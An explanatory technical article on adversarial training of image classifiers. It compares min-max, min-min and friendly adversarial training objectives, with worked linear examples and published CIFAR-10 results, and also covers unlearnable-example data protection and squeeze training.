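# Min-max and min-min objectives in adversarial training of neural networks

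## What does standard adversarial training minimise and maximise?

Adversarial training teaches a neural network, usually an image classifier, to keep giving the right answer when someone has altered its input to fool it. Throughout training, an attack algorithm alters the training inputs, and the network learns from the altered inputs with their correct labels. The standard method is a min-max problem because the attack looks for the alteration that maximises the loss, and training then tries to minimise the loss on the altered input.

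*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proposed a min-min alternative called friendly adversarial training. It picks the altered input with the lowest loss among those the network gets wrong. This gives milder training examples than standard adversarial training does, and the practical worry is whether a network trained on them withstands a stronger attack later.

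Adversarial training is the most widely used defence, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026), and among the most effective, according to *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026). Its main drawback is lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also notes this drawback, but lists adversarial training among the most promising defences.

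### Adversarial examples and the perturbation ball

An adversarial example is an input altered within a small allowed range so that a classifier misclassifies it. The alteration can be too small to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixels of a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave the photograph a different label. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they allowed changes of up to a quarter of the brightness range, and one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

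Their explanation starts with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If every input value shifts by a small amount epsilon, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the total changes by epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of inputs, although no single input moves by more than epsilon. An image has thousands of pixel values, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way, and the error rates above are their evidence.

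The allowed range needs an exact definition before anyone can train against it. The usual choice is the perturbation ball, which contains all inputs within distance epsilon of the original. Distance here normally means the largest change to any one pixel value, so the "ball" is really a box:

$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : |x'_j - x_j| \le \epsilon \text{ for every coordinate } j\}$$

The box approximates the set of images that look the same to a person. It is convenient, but it excludes many harmless changes, such as a small rotation, that would shift many pixel values by more than epsilon.

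### Losses, margin and accuracy

A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is negative when the prediction is wrong. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and its average over a dataset is the classification error.

People care about the error, but it is a poor training objective. The 0-1 loss is flat almost everywhere and jumps where the prediction changes, so its gradient does not show which way to move the weights. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) point out in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that minimising the 0-1 loss is NP-hard in general, even without an attacker (epsilon = 0). Training therefore replaces the 0-1 loss with a smooth function called a surrogate loss.

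The common surrogate is cross-entropy. The network first turns its scores $z_k$ into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the loss is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. With two classes this depends only on the margin $m$ and reduces to the logistic loss:

$$\ell = \log(1 + e^{-m})$$

The logistic loss falls smoothly as the margin grows but never reaches zero. In base-2 logarithms it is never below the 0-1 loss, so lowering its average also lowers an upper bound on the error rate. The numbers below use natural logarithms, as most software does. With more classes, the loss is less closely tied to whether the prediction is right. For ten classes, a cross-entropy between about 0.69 and 2.30 can occur with either a right or a wrong prediction.

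Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test inputs, and robust accuracy is accuracy on test inputs altered by a named attack. Ideally, a test input would count as safe only if the classifier were right at every point in its perturbation ball. An attack checks only some of those points, so the robust accuracy measured with it is an upper bound on the ideal figure. A stronger attack can lower the measured accuracy without any change to the network, which is why the attack's name matters.

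### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard formulation. For a network $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, a surrogate loss $\ell$ and $n$ training pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x_i)} \ell(f_\theta(x'), y_i)$$

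The inner maximisation and the outer minimisation use the same loss. The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and finds the point in the ball around $x_i$ where the loss is highest. The outer minimisation is the training, which leaves the inputs alone and chooses weights that make those highest losses small on average.

This objective is appealing because solving it would provide a guarantee. If the highest loss in a ball is small, the loss is small everywhere in the ball, and no allowed alteration can fool the network there, whichever algorithm the attacker uses. Earlier defences mostly targeted particular attacks and offered no such guarantee. But the guarantee depends on finding the true maximum, and a deep network's loss has many local maxima as a function of the input.

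### One training update

The usual tool for the inner problem is projected gradient descent, or PGD, an attack that climbs the loss in small steps and returns to the perturbation ball after each. One step is

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\left( x^{(t)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left( \nabla_{x^{(t)}} \ell(f_\theta(x^{(t)}), y) \right) \right)$$

$x$ is the clean input and $x^{(t)}$ is the altered input after $t$ steps. The starting point $x^{(0)}$ is either $x$ itself or $x$ plus a little random noise. The gradient $\nabla_{x^{(t)}} \ell$ gives how fast the loss would rise with each input value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or -1, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far every value moves. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value that is more than epsilon from its original back to that limit. The procedure is called "descent" because it descends on the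 negative of the loss. PGD-20 takes 20 such steps. The older fast gradient sign method, FGSM, takes a single step of length epsilon.

A training update then runs as follows. The algorithm draws a small batch of training inputs and runs PGD on each one with the current weights, which gives an attacked input $\tilde{x}_i$. It treats $\tilde{x}_i$ as an ordinary, fixed training input, a shortcut that Mądry and colleagues defend with Danskin's theorem, a classical result about the gradients of maxima. It computes the gradient of the loss at $\tilde{x}_i$ with respect to the weights, averages over the batch of size $b$, and moves the weights a small distance against it:

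$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \frac{1}{b} \sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla_\theta \, \ell(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i), y_i)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The next time the same image comes up the weights have changed, so the algorithm runs the attack again from scratch. This is expensive. With ten PGD steps, each update needs ten extra passes through the network just to prepare its inputs.

Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD finds the maximum by starting it from 100,000 random points in the ball around individual test images and running it each time until the loss levelled off. The runs ended at many points, far apart from each other, with very similar loss values and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients will not do much better than PGD. The experiment supports this as far as random restarts can, but they acknowledge that it does not rule out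 isolated points with much higher loss.

The quality of the inner search strongly affects what the network learns. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at large epsilon, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of examples that a single step produces and showed no robustness to PGD. But when they trained small networks against PGD, a stronger attack, the networks predicted one fixed class for every input, even though they could learn an accurate classifier from clean data.

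### A linear example

A small linear classifier can illustrate both halves of the objective with calculations done by hand. The classes are +1 and -1, and the classifier has weights $w = (2, -1)$ and predicts +1 when $w \cdot x$ is positive. The input is $x = (0.5, 0.5)$ and its label is +1. The margin is $2 \times 0.5 - 1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, so the prediction is correct, and the logistic loss is 0.474. Epsilon is 0.4, so each coordinate may range from 0.1 to 0.9, and the PGD step size is 0.1.

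To raise the loss, PGD has to lower the margin. The first weight is positive and the second is negative, so PGD should decrease the first coordinate and increase the second. The sign of the loss gradient is $(-1, +1)$ at every point, and each step lowers the margin by $0.1 \times (2 + 1) = 0.3$.

| PGD steps taken | Input | Margin | 0-1 loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.474 |
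| 1 | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.598 |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.7) | -0.1 | 1 | 0.744 |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.8) | -0.4 | 1 | 0.913 |
| 4 | (0.1, 0.9) | -0.7 | 1 | 1.103 |

After four steps the input is at a corner of the ball. A fifth step would take it to (0.0, 1.0), and the projection would return it to (0.1, 0.9). In the linear case this corner is the exact maximum. Goodfellow and colleagues showed for logistic regression that the worst possible margin is the clean margin minus epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights, which here is $0.5 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.7$.

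The prediction becomes wrong at the second step, after which the 0-1 loss cannot increase. PGD continues to the corner because the surrogate loss can still increase, and the standard method trains on that point.

With a learning rate of 0.1, one weight update at the fixed input (0.1, 0.9) changes the weights from (2, -1) to about (2.007, -0.940). The loss at that corner drops from 1.103 to 1.067. The sum of the absolute weights also drops, from 3 to about 2.947, so a perturbation of a given size now does slightly less damage. An ordinary update on the clean input would instead add 0.019 to each weight and leave the sum at 3, which would raise the margin slightly without making the classifier less sensitive to the attack.

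The mechanics are the same in a deep network, except that the gradient's sign can change from one step to the next and there is no formula for the worst point.

### CIFAR-10 and the usual settings

Most experiments on these questions use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images in ten classes such as aeroplane, deer and truck. Researchers train on 50,000 images and test on the other 10,000. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels and has 3,072 colour values, which run from 0 to 255. The usual epsilon is 8/255, which means the attack may change each value by at most 8, or about 3% of the range.

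Mądry and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with seven PGD steps of size 2 on the same scale. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture trained on clean images. The network was much harder to fool than an ordinary one, but its accuracy still fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

These settings have changed little since. Gonçalves and colleagues report a 2026 baseline that uses PGD-10 for training and a smaller network, ResNet-18. Its accuracy is 85.04% on clean images, 49.12% under PGD-20 and 44.28% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that is now the standard test. So PGD-20 misses adversarial examples for about one test image in twenty on this network, and robust accuracy measured with PGD alone is best treated as a slight overestimate. The gap can be far larger in a network with gradient masking,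 where gradient-based attacks fail although adversarial examples exist.

### TRADES and MART

Two variants of the standard method have become benchmarks in their own right. TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts from an identity: the robust error equals the clean error plus the boundary error, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attack to push them across. The training loss has one term for each part,

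$$\ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \mathrm{KL}\left(f_\theta(x) \,\|\, f_\theta(x')\right)$$

The first term is cross-entropy on the clean input. The second penalises any change in the network's output within the ball, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The attack therefore searches for the point where the output differs most from the clean output, without using the label. The coefficient $\beta$ (written $1/\lambda$ in the original) sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. On a ResNet-18, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 26.5% to 50.6% but reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. A larger network with $\beta = 6$ reached 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy.

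MART, short for misclassification aware adversarial training, comes from Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*. They took a network that got 13% of its clean training images wrong and retrained it without attacking those images. Robustness fell sharply, whereas sparing an equal number of correctly classified images made little difference. MART accordingly puts extra weight on the images that the network finds hard:

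$$\mathrm{BCE}(f_\theta(\tilde{x}), y) + \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\left(f_\theta(x) \,\|\, f_\theta(\tilde{x})\right) (1 - p_y(x))$$

The attacked input $\tilde{x}$ comes from ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy. Boosted cross-entropy (BCE) adds a second term to the usual loss, which penalises a high probability for the strongest wrong class. The factor $1 - p_y(x)$ is large when the network assigns a low probability to the clean image's correct class, so the divergence penalty falls mainly on such images. On a ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues measured 55.57% robust accuracy for MART under PGD-20, against 50.25% for TRADES and 47.55% for standard adversarial training. Clean accuracy was between 82.9% and 84.4% for all three. Zhang, Xu and colleagues later added early stopping to the attacks in both TRADES and MART.

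## What happens if the inner maximisation is simply replaced by a minimisation?

Changing one word in the standard objective gives the unconstrained min-min objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x_i)} \ell(f_\theta(x'), y_i)$$

The perturbation and the weights are now both chosen to lower the loss. The code barely changes, since PGD only has to subtract the signed gradient instead of adding it. But the objective no longer has much to do with robustness, which is easiest to see with the 0-1 loss. Under the min-max objective, an input counts as an error if the network misclassifies any point in its perturbation ball. Under the min-min objective, it counts as an error only if the network misclassifies every point in the ball, so an input can count as correct even when an attacker can find a point in the ball that the network misclassifies.

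### The linear example in reverse

In the earlier linear example, with weights (2, -1) and an epsilon of 0.4, the loss-minimising perturbation moves the input from (0.5, 0.5) to the corner (0.9, 0.1). The margin rises from 0.5 to 1.7 and the logistic loss falls from 0.474 to 0.168.

The best margin in the ball is the clean margin plus epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights, which adds 1.2 here. An input with a clean margin of -1.0 would therefore reach 0.2 and count as correctly classified, even though the classifier gets the unaltered input badly wrong.

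The weight update does not help much either. The table compares one update at three possible training inputs, with a learning rate of 0.1. Before the update, the absolute values of the weights sum to 3 and the worst margin in the ball is -0.7.

| Training input | Sum of absolute weights after the update | Worst margin after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Highest loss, (0.1, 0.9) | 2.947 | -0.645 |
| Clean, (0.5, 0.5) | 3.000 | -0.681 |
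| Lowest loss, (0.9, 0.1) | 3.012 | -0.697 |

The min-min update improves the worst margin by only 0.003, less than ordinary training on the clean input does, and makes the classifier slightly more sensitive to perturbations. The sum of the absolute weights is added to the best margin, so larger weights lower the min-min loss. In the min-max loss, this term is subtracted from the margin instead.

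### Networks that already satisfy the objective

Deep networks have no such formula, but there are measurements. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, studied a "false friend" who alters test images so that a bad network passes its evaluation. They call an input a hypocritical example if the network misclassifies the original but gets the slightly altered version right. To find such examples they ran PGD downhill on the loss, which is the inner step of the min-min objective. These are some of their CIFAR-10 accuracies, in per cent, with epsilon at 8/255:

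| Network | Clean images | Adversarial perturbations | Loss-minimising perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 94.38 | 0.00 | 100.00 |
| ResNet-18, standard adversarial training | 84.08 | 51.98 | 96.92 |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 81.05 | 53.32 | 95.17 |
| Wide residual network trained on random labels | 10.21 | 0.00 | 100.00 |
| Small fully connected network, untrained | 8.56 | 0.00 | 99.56 |

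The last column is 100 minus the min-min error. Used as a robustness score, it ranks the networks backwards. The ordinary network has no robustness but scores perfectly, while the two robust networks score lowest. A network that learned from random labels also scores perfectly. Tao and colleagues did not train anything on the min-min objective, but the table suggests that a network would need to learn little to do well on it.

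They also prove an identity that explains the pattern. Rearranged, it shows that the min-min error equals the clean error multiplied by the share of mistakes that no perturbation can hide. A network can therefore achieve a lower min-min error either by making fewer mistakes or by making mistakes that are easier to hide, which means being more sensitive to small changes. For the adversarially trained network, the clean error is 15.92% and perturbations can hide about four fifths of the mistakes, which leaves a min-min error of 3.08%.

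### Unlearnable examples

The best-known use of the min-min objective is to spoil data on purpose. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, wanted to let people publish photographs that are useless for training, for instance to a company that collects faces from the internet. Their method adds noise $\delta_i$ to each image, found by solving

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(f'_\theta(x_i + \delta_i), y_i)$$

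This is the unconstrained min-min objective again, a bilevel problem in which one optimisation is nested inside another. The network $f'$ is used only to generate the noise. On CIFAR-10 the algorithm alternates ten weight updates with 20 PGD steps that reduce the loss on every training image, and stops when $f'$ misclassifies fewer than 1% of the noisy images. The owner then publishes the noisy images and cannot change them afterwards.

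With epsilon at 8/255, a new ResNet-18 trained on the noisy images reached 19.93% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 94.77% when trained on clean images. A variant with one shared noise pattern per class lowered accuracy to 16.42%, where random guessing would give 10%. The noise also lowered accuracy for other architectures, such as DenseNet-121, which fell from 95.04% to 20.25%.

The protection depends on how much of the training set carries the noise. When Huang and colleagues altered 80% of the images and left 20% clean, accuracy was 86.85%, compared with 84.30% when they trained on the clean images alone. The altered images therefore contributed little, but they did not stop the network from learning from the clean ones. This may be enough to protect an individual. In a face recognition test, the network recognised 50 protected people 16% of the time and everyone else 86% of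 the time.

Huang and colleagues argue that the noise works because an image with almost no loss leaves the network almost nothing to correct, so the network does not learn from it. A common alternative explanation is that the noise acts as a shortcut, a simple pattern that lets the network predict the label without using the real content. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) fits this view, since it makes unlearnable data using only linear classifiers. It also recounts earlier findings that training images altered to *raise* the loss can mislead a network too, if the attack runs for 250 steps instead of 20, so data can be made unlearnable without lowering the loss.

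In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) find the shortcut account incomplete. Linear classifiers trained on such data still reach over 30% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, although a linear shortcut ought to hurt them most, and some effective kinds of noise are not linearly separable. They look at mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, between a network's features for clean and for noisy images. Across the methods they tested, those that reduced mutual information more tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Noise designed to reduce mutual information left a ResNet-18 with 9.95% accuracy, compared with 24.17% for Huang and colleagues' noise in the same comparison. The correlation supports their account but doesn't establish which is the cause. The designed noise is better evidence because it tested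 a prediction that could have failed.

The noise here is fixed before the second network starts to learn, whereas a min-min training method would recompute it at every update. This difference matters when applying the results to adversarial training. The accuracy figures are for networks trained on the output of the min-min problem, not for $f'$ itself.

### How adversarial training undoes the noise

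Putting the maximisation back removes most of the protection. Huang and colleagues found that adversarial training on their noisy CIFAR-10 images reached about 85% clean accuracy. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Better Safe Than Sorry*. If the noise moved an image by at most epsilon, the original lies in the epsilon-ball around the noisy version, so the highest loss in that ball is at least as high as the loss on the original. Adversarial training on the noisy data therefore minimises an upper bound on the ordinary loss on the clean data.

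The argument needs a training ball at least as large as the noise. In practice a smaller one can do, as Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, found with noise of size 8/255. Their table of clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, also includes a stronger noise of their own:

| Epsilon in adversarial training | Clean training data | Original min-min noise | Robust noise |
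|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.66 | 13.20 | 27.09 |
| 1/255 | 93.74 | 22.08 | 28.21 |
| 2/255 | 92.37 | 71.43 | 30.69 |
| 3/255 | 90.90 | 87.71 | 35.80 |
| 4/255 | 89.51 | 88.62 | 48.16 |

At 4/255, half the size of the noise, the original protection has almost disappeared. The robust noise comes from a min-min-max objective, which anticipates the adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|u_i\|_\infty \le r} \; \max_{\|a_i\|_\infty \le s} \; \ell(f'_\theta(x_i + u_i + a_i), y_i)$$

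The protective noise $u_i$, of size at most $r$, has to keep the loss low even after an attacker adds the worst perturbation $a_i$, of size at most $s$. This can only work if $r$ is larger than $s$. Otherwise the attacker can choose $a_i = -u_i$, which restores the original image, so the inner value is never below the clean loss. Fu and colleagues used $r = 8/255$ and $s = 4/255$ for the last column of the table.

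Their noise is fairly fragile, though. They had to average the loss over random image transformations while making it, and without this step accuracy under adversarial training at 4/255 went back up to 89.41%. Against a DenseNet-121, even the full method lowered accuracy only slightly, from 83.27% on clean data to 81.48%.

Later work mostly tries to make the noise more robust. *Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023) trains it against random perturbations instead of worst-case ones. Two overviews, *SoK* (2026) and *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026), also cover a provable variant that gives certified upper bounds on the test accuracy a model can reach. The weakness of the original version is now widely accepted. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026), for example, gives adversarial training as the reason for the min-min-max version.

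### Loss-minimising noise against adversarial training

Adversarial training on images perturbed to minimise the loss can raise clean accuracy while lowering robustness, so checking clean accuracy alone can miss the harm. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) added loss-minimising noise of size 8/255 to the CIFAR-10 training images, then ran standard adversarial training with the same epsilon. Clean accuracy rose from 82.17% to 88.07%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.99% to 35.44%.

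In the linear example, the noise moves the training input from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1). An attack with the same epsilon moves it back to (0.5, 0.5), so the classifier makes the same update as it would when training on the clean input without an attack.

Tao and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple data model in which one feature predicts the label strongly and many predict it weakly. After the noise strengthens every feature by epsilon, the best linear classifier under adversarial training is the one that ordinary training would find on clean data. This classifier relies on all the weak features, and its accuracy under attack can be below 1%. Noise of the same size that instead raises the loss does no harm in this model, because adversarial training still produces a classifier that ignores the weak features.

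The harm depends heavily on the source of the noise. Huang and colleagues' noise, also loss-minimising, left AutoAttack accuracy at 47.25% in the same experiment. The harmful noise came from a network that Tao and colleagues had briefly trained to be slightly robust, with epsilon at 2/255. Training with a larger ball defends against it. In theory, a radius twice the size of the noise is always sufficient, since that ball contains the whole original ball. In their experiments, a radius of 14/255 restored AutoAttack accuracy to 48.63% but lowered clean accuracy to 80.00%.

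### Collaborative examples and squeeze training

So far, low-loss points have been useless or harmful for robustness. Li, Guo and colleagues (2022) found a way to use them in *Squeeze Training for Adversarial Robustness*. They define a collaborative example as a point in the ball with a much lower loss than the clean input. On an ordinary ResNet-18, 100 small PGD steps to minimise the loss reduced the average cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 test images from about 0.2 to almost zero. The loss was harder to reduce that far on adversarially trained networks, probably because it is flatter around each image.

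This suggests treating a very low loss nearby as a symptom of sensitivity. Their first experiment trained a network on

$$\ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(f_\theta(x^{\mathrm{col}}), f_\theta(x)\right)$$

where $x^{\mathrm{col}}$ is the collaborative example. The second term penalises the difference between the outputs at the two points. The network never saw an adversarial example, yet its accuracy under PGD rose well above the roughly 0% of ordinary training. It stayed considerably below TRADES, however, and robust overfitting, the late fall in robust test accuracy, looked worse than with existing methods.

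This experiment has the same inner step as the min-min objective but trains the weights differently. The min-min objective trains them to lower the loss at $x^{\mathrm{col}}$, whereas here a low loss at that point adds to the penalty unless the clean input has a similar output.

Squeeze training extends the penalty to both ends of the ball. It searches for a pair of points, an adversarial $x^{\mathrm{adv}}$ and a collaborative $x^{\mathrm{col}}$, whose outputs differ as much as possible:

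$$\min_\theta \sum_i \left[ \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \beta \max_{x_i^{\mathrm{adv}},\, x_i^{\mathrm{col}} \in B_\epsilon(x_i)} D\left(f_\theta(x_i^{\mathrm{adv}}), f_\theta(x_i^{\mathrm{col}})\right) \right]$$

A constraint keeps the probability of the correct class at the clean input between its values at the two points. $D$ is a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At each step, the algorithm moves both points to increase $D$, and the weight update then reduces it. This makes it a min-max method, even though it uses low-loss points.

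Li and colleagues trained each ResNet-18 seven times and report the average accuracy as a percentage. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | SVHN, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.78 | 47.63 | 24.60 | 45.96 |
| TRADES | 82.41 | 49.37 | 24.71 | 49.51 |
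| MART | 80.70 | 47.49 | 25.13 | 44.98 |
| Squeeze training | 83.10 | 50.50 | 25.61 | 50.54 |

Squeeze training beats TRADES on CIFAR-10 by about one percentage point, much more than the variation between runs, without reducing clean accuracy. On a larger network, WRN-34-10, the gain is smaller, with 53.54% for squeeze training and 52.94% for TRADES. Squeeze training computes two altered inputs per image, so the extra computation might explain the difference. But when Li and colleagues gave TRADES two altered inputs as well, it reached only 49.47% on CIFAR-10. The modest improvement therefore seems to come from including the collaborative side.

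### The condition a min-min objective needs

Squeeze training gets robustness from low-loss points by penalising a difference between the network's outputs. A method that keeps the min-min form, using the same loss to choose the perturbation and the weights, must instead exclude from the inner search every point that the network already classifies correctly.

Friendly adversarial training restricts the inner minimisation to misclassified points in the ball. With two classes, the logistic loss at such a point is at least 0.693, so training can no longer make the loss term small by lowering the loss at easy points. It can only remove the term by leaving no misclassified point in the ball, which makes the network robust there.

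## How does friendly adversarial training choose its examples?

Friendly adversarial training keeps the outer minimisation of the standard method and changes only the rule for choosing the training input. Among all the points in the perturbation ball that the network gets wrong by a large enough amount, Zhang and colleagues take the one with the lowest loss:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \arg\min_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x_i)} \ell(f_\theta(x'), y_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell(f_\theta(x'), y_i) - \min_{y} \ell(f_\theta(x'), y) \ge \rho$$

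The weight update then lowers the loss at $\tilde{x}_i$ as usual. The constraint compares the loss for the correct label with the loss for the class the network predicts, which is the smallest loss any label would give at that point. The two losses are equal when the prediction is right. When it is wrong, the correct label has the higher loss, and the constraint requires the difference to be at least $\rho$, a small positive constant.

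Some balls contain no such point, for instance because the network classifies every point in them correctly. The method then takes the point with the highest loss, as standard adversarial training does. The formula omits this case, but the upper-bound theorem that Zhang and colleagues offer as a justification includes it, and their algorithm handles it automatically.

### What rho does

For cross-entropy, the loss for label $k$ is $\log \sum_j e^{z_j} - z_k$. The first part is the same for every label and cancels in the difference, so the constraint becomes

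$$\max_k z_k - z_{y_i} \ge \rho$$

At a misclassified point, the left side is the margin with its sign reversed. The constraint therefore requires a margin of $-\rho$ or lower.

This also puts a lower limit on the training loss. The predicted class must be at least $e^\rho$ times as probable as the correct one, so the correct class has a probability of at most $1/(1+e^\rho)$ and the loss is at least $\log(1+e^\rho)$. This limit is 0.744 for $\rho = 0.1$ and 0.913 for $\rho = 0.4$. With two classes, the chosen point has exactly this loss whenever the ball contains points with margins on both sides of $-\rho$. The network may be much more wrong elsewhere in the ball, but that does not affect the training loss.

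The constraint excludes points only if $\rho$ is strictly positive. The smallest loss over all labels is never larger than the loss for the correct label, so at $\rho = 0$ every point satisfies the constraint, including the correctly classified ones. The objective is then the unconstrained min-min objective, which an ordinary network with no robustness already satisfies. If $\rho$ is so large that no point in the ball satisfies the constraint, the method always uses the point with the highest loss, as in the min-max objective. Intermediate values of $\rho$ give an objective between these two.

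Zhang and colleagues also give a version that measures the gap in probability instead of loss. Among the points where the predicted class is more probable than the correct class by at least $\rho$, it takes the one where the correct class is most probable. With two classes, this only rescales $\rho$. For example, $\rho = 0.1$ limits the correct class's probability to 0.45, which corresponds to a margin of about -0.20 instead of -0.10. With more classes, the two versions can choose different points, because the loss version limits the ratio of the two probabilities and the probability version limits their difference.

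### The early-stopped attack

Finding the misclassified point with the lowest loss is a hard search problem in a deep network, just like finding the maximum. Zhang and colleagues approximate it by running ordinary PGD and stopping early. Their attack, PGD-K-tau, has two settings: K is the maximum number of steps, and tau is the number of extra steps after the first misclassification. In words, it runs as follows:

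```
start at the clean input
repeat at most K times:
    if the prediction is wrong and tau is 0, stop
    if the prediction is wrong, subtract 1 from tau
    take one PGD step: move uphill on the loss, return to the ball
return the current input
```

The attack checks the prediction before each step, starting with the clean input. While the prediction is right, the attack proceeds as normal PGD. Once the prediction is wrong, each further step uses up one unit of tau, and the attack stops when none are left. If the prediction never becomes wrong, a case the formula leaves out, the attack takes all K steps and returns a correctly classified point with a high loss.

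*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) condenses the stopping rule into one line. In the notation used here, the number of steps is

$$t_{\mathrm{stop}} = \min\{t_{\mathrm{first}} + \tau, \; K\}$$

where $t_{\mathrm{first}}$ is the number of steps before the first misclassification. The formula assumes that a misclassified input stays misclassified as the attack continues. If a step happens to make the prediction right again, PGD-K-tau pauses the countdown until the next wrong prediction.

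Setting tau equal to K gives standard PGD. Even for an image the model misclassifies from the start, the countdown takes K steps to reach zero, and the attack runs for only K steps.

When tau is 0, the attack returns images that the network already misclassifies unaltered, so the network trains on the clean versions. This raises some concern because Wang and colleagues found in their work on MART that leaving such images unattacked sharply reduced robustness. However, they fixed the set of images in advance, whereas friendly adversarial training exempts an image only while the current network misclassifies it. Setting tau to 1 or more removes the exemption.

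In most of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues set K to 10 and the step size to 0.007, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and epsilon at about 0.031. A pixel value can therefore move from the centre of the ball to its edge in five steps. They suggest choosing tau from 0, 1, 2 and 3. Three extra steps can move a value by 0.021, two thirds of epsilon, so even these small values of tau cover a wide range of attacks.

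The released code, *Friendly Adversarial Training*, adds randomness that the printed algorithm lacks. In the main version, the attack starts from a random point in the ball instead of the clean image, and each step includes a little noise to help the search escape local optima. A misclassified clean image therefore usually enters training with random noise on it, even when tau is 0.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues tell users of this code to reproduce standard adversarial training by setting tau to 10 and passing "False" to the option that changes tau during training. But the program converts that word with Python's `bool` function, which turns any non-empty text into True. The option therefore stays on, and tau never gets above 2 in the main version.

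### The linear example, stopped early

In the linear example, with weights (2, -1) and a step size of 0.1, PGD first produces a wrong prediction at its second step. The table shows where the attack stops when K is 4. The last column gives the worst margin in the ball after one weight update with a learning rate of 0.1. Before the update, that margin is -0.7.

| Attack | Steps | Training input | Margin | Logistic loss | Worst margin after the update |
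|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-4-0 | 2 | (0.3, 0.7) | -0.1 | 0.744 | -0.665 |
| PGD-4-1 | 3 | (0.2, 0.8) | -0.4 | 0.913 | -0.656 |
| Full PGD-4 | 4 | (0.1, 0.9) | -0.7 | 1.103 | -0.645 |

All three updates make the classifier more robust at this input. Training on the mildest input gives nearly two thirds of the improvement from the full attack, and almost twice the improvement from the clean input. Training on the clean input leaves the worst margin at -0.681.

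A second input, (1.2, 0.4), also has the label +1 and starts with a margin of 2.0. Four steps take it to (0.8, 0.8), where the margin is still 0.8 and the loss is 0.371. The network's prediction stays correct at every step, so the early-stopped attack runs to the end and returns the same point as full PGD. The two methods differ only on inputs where the attack causes a wrong prediction, and there are fewer such inputs as the network becomes more robust.

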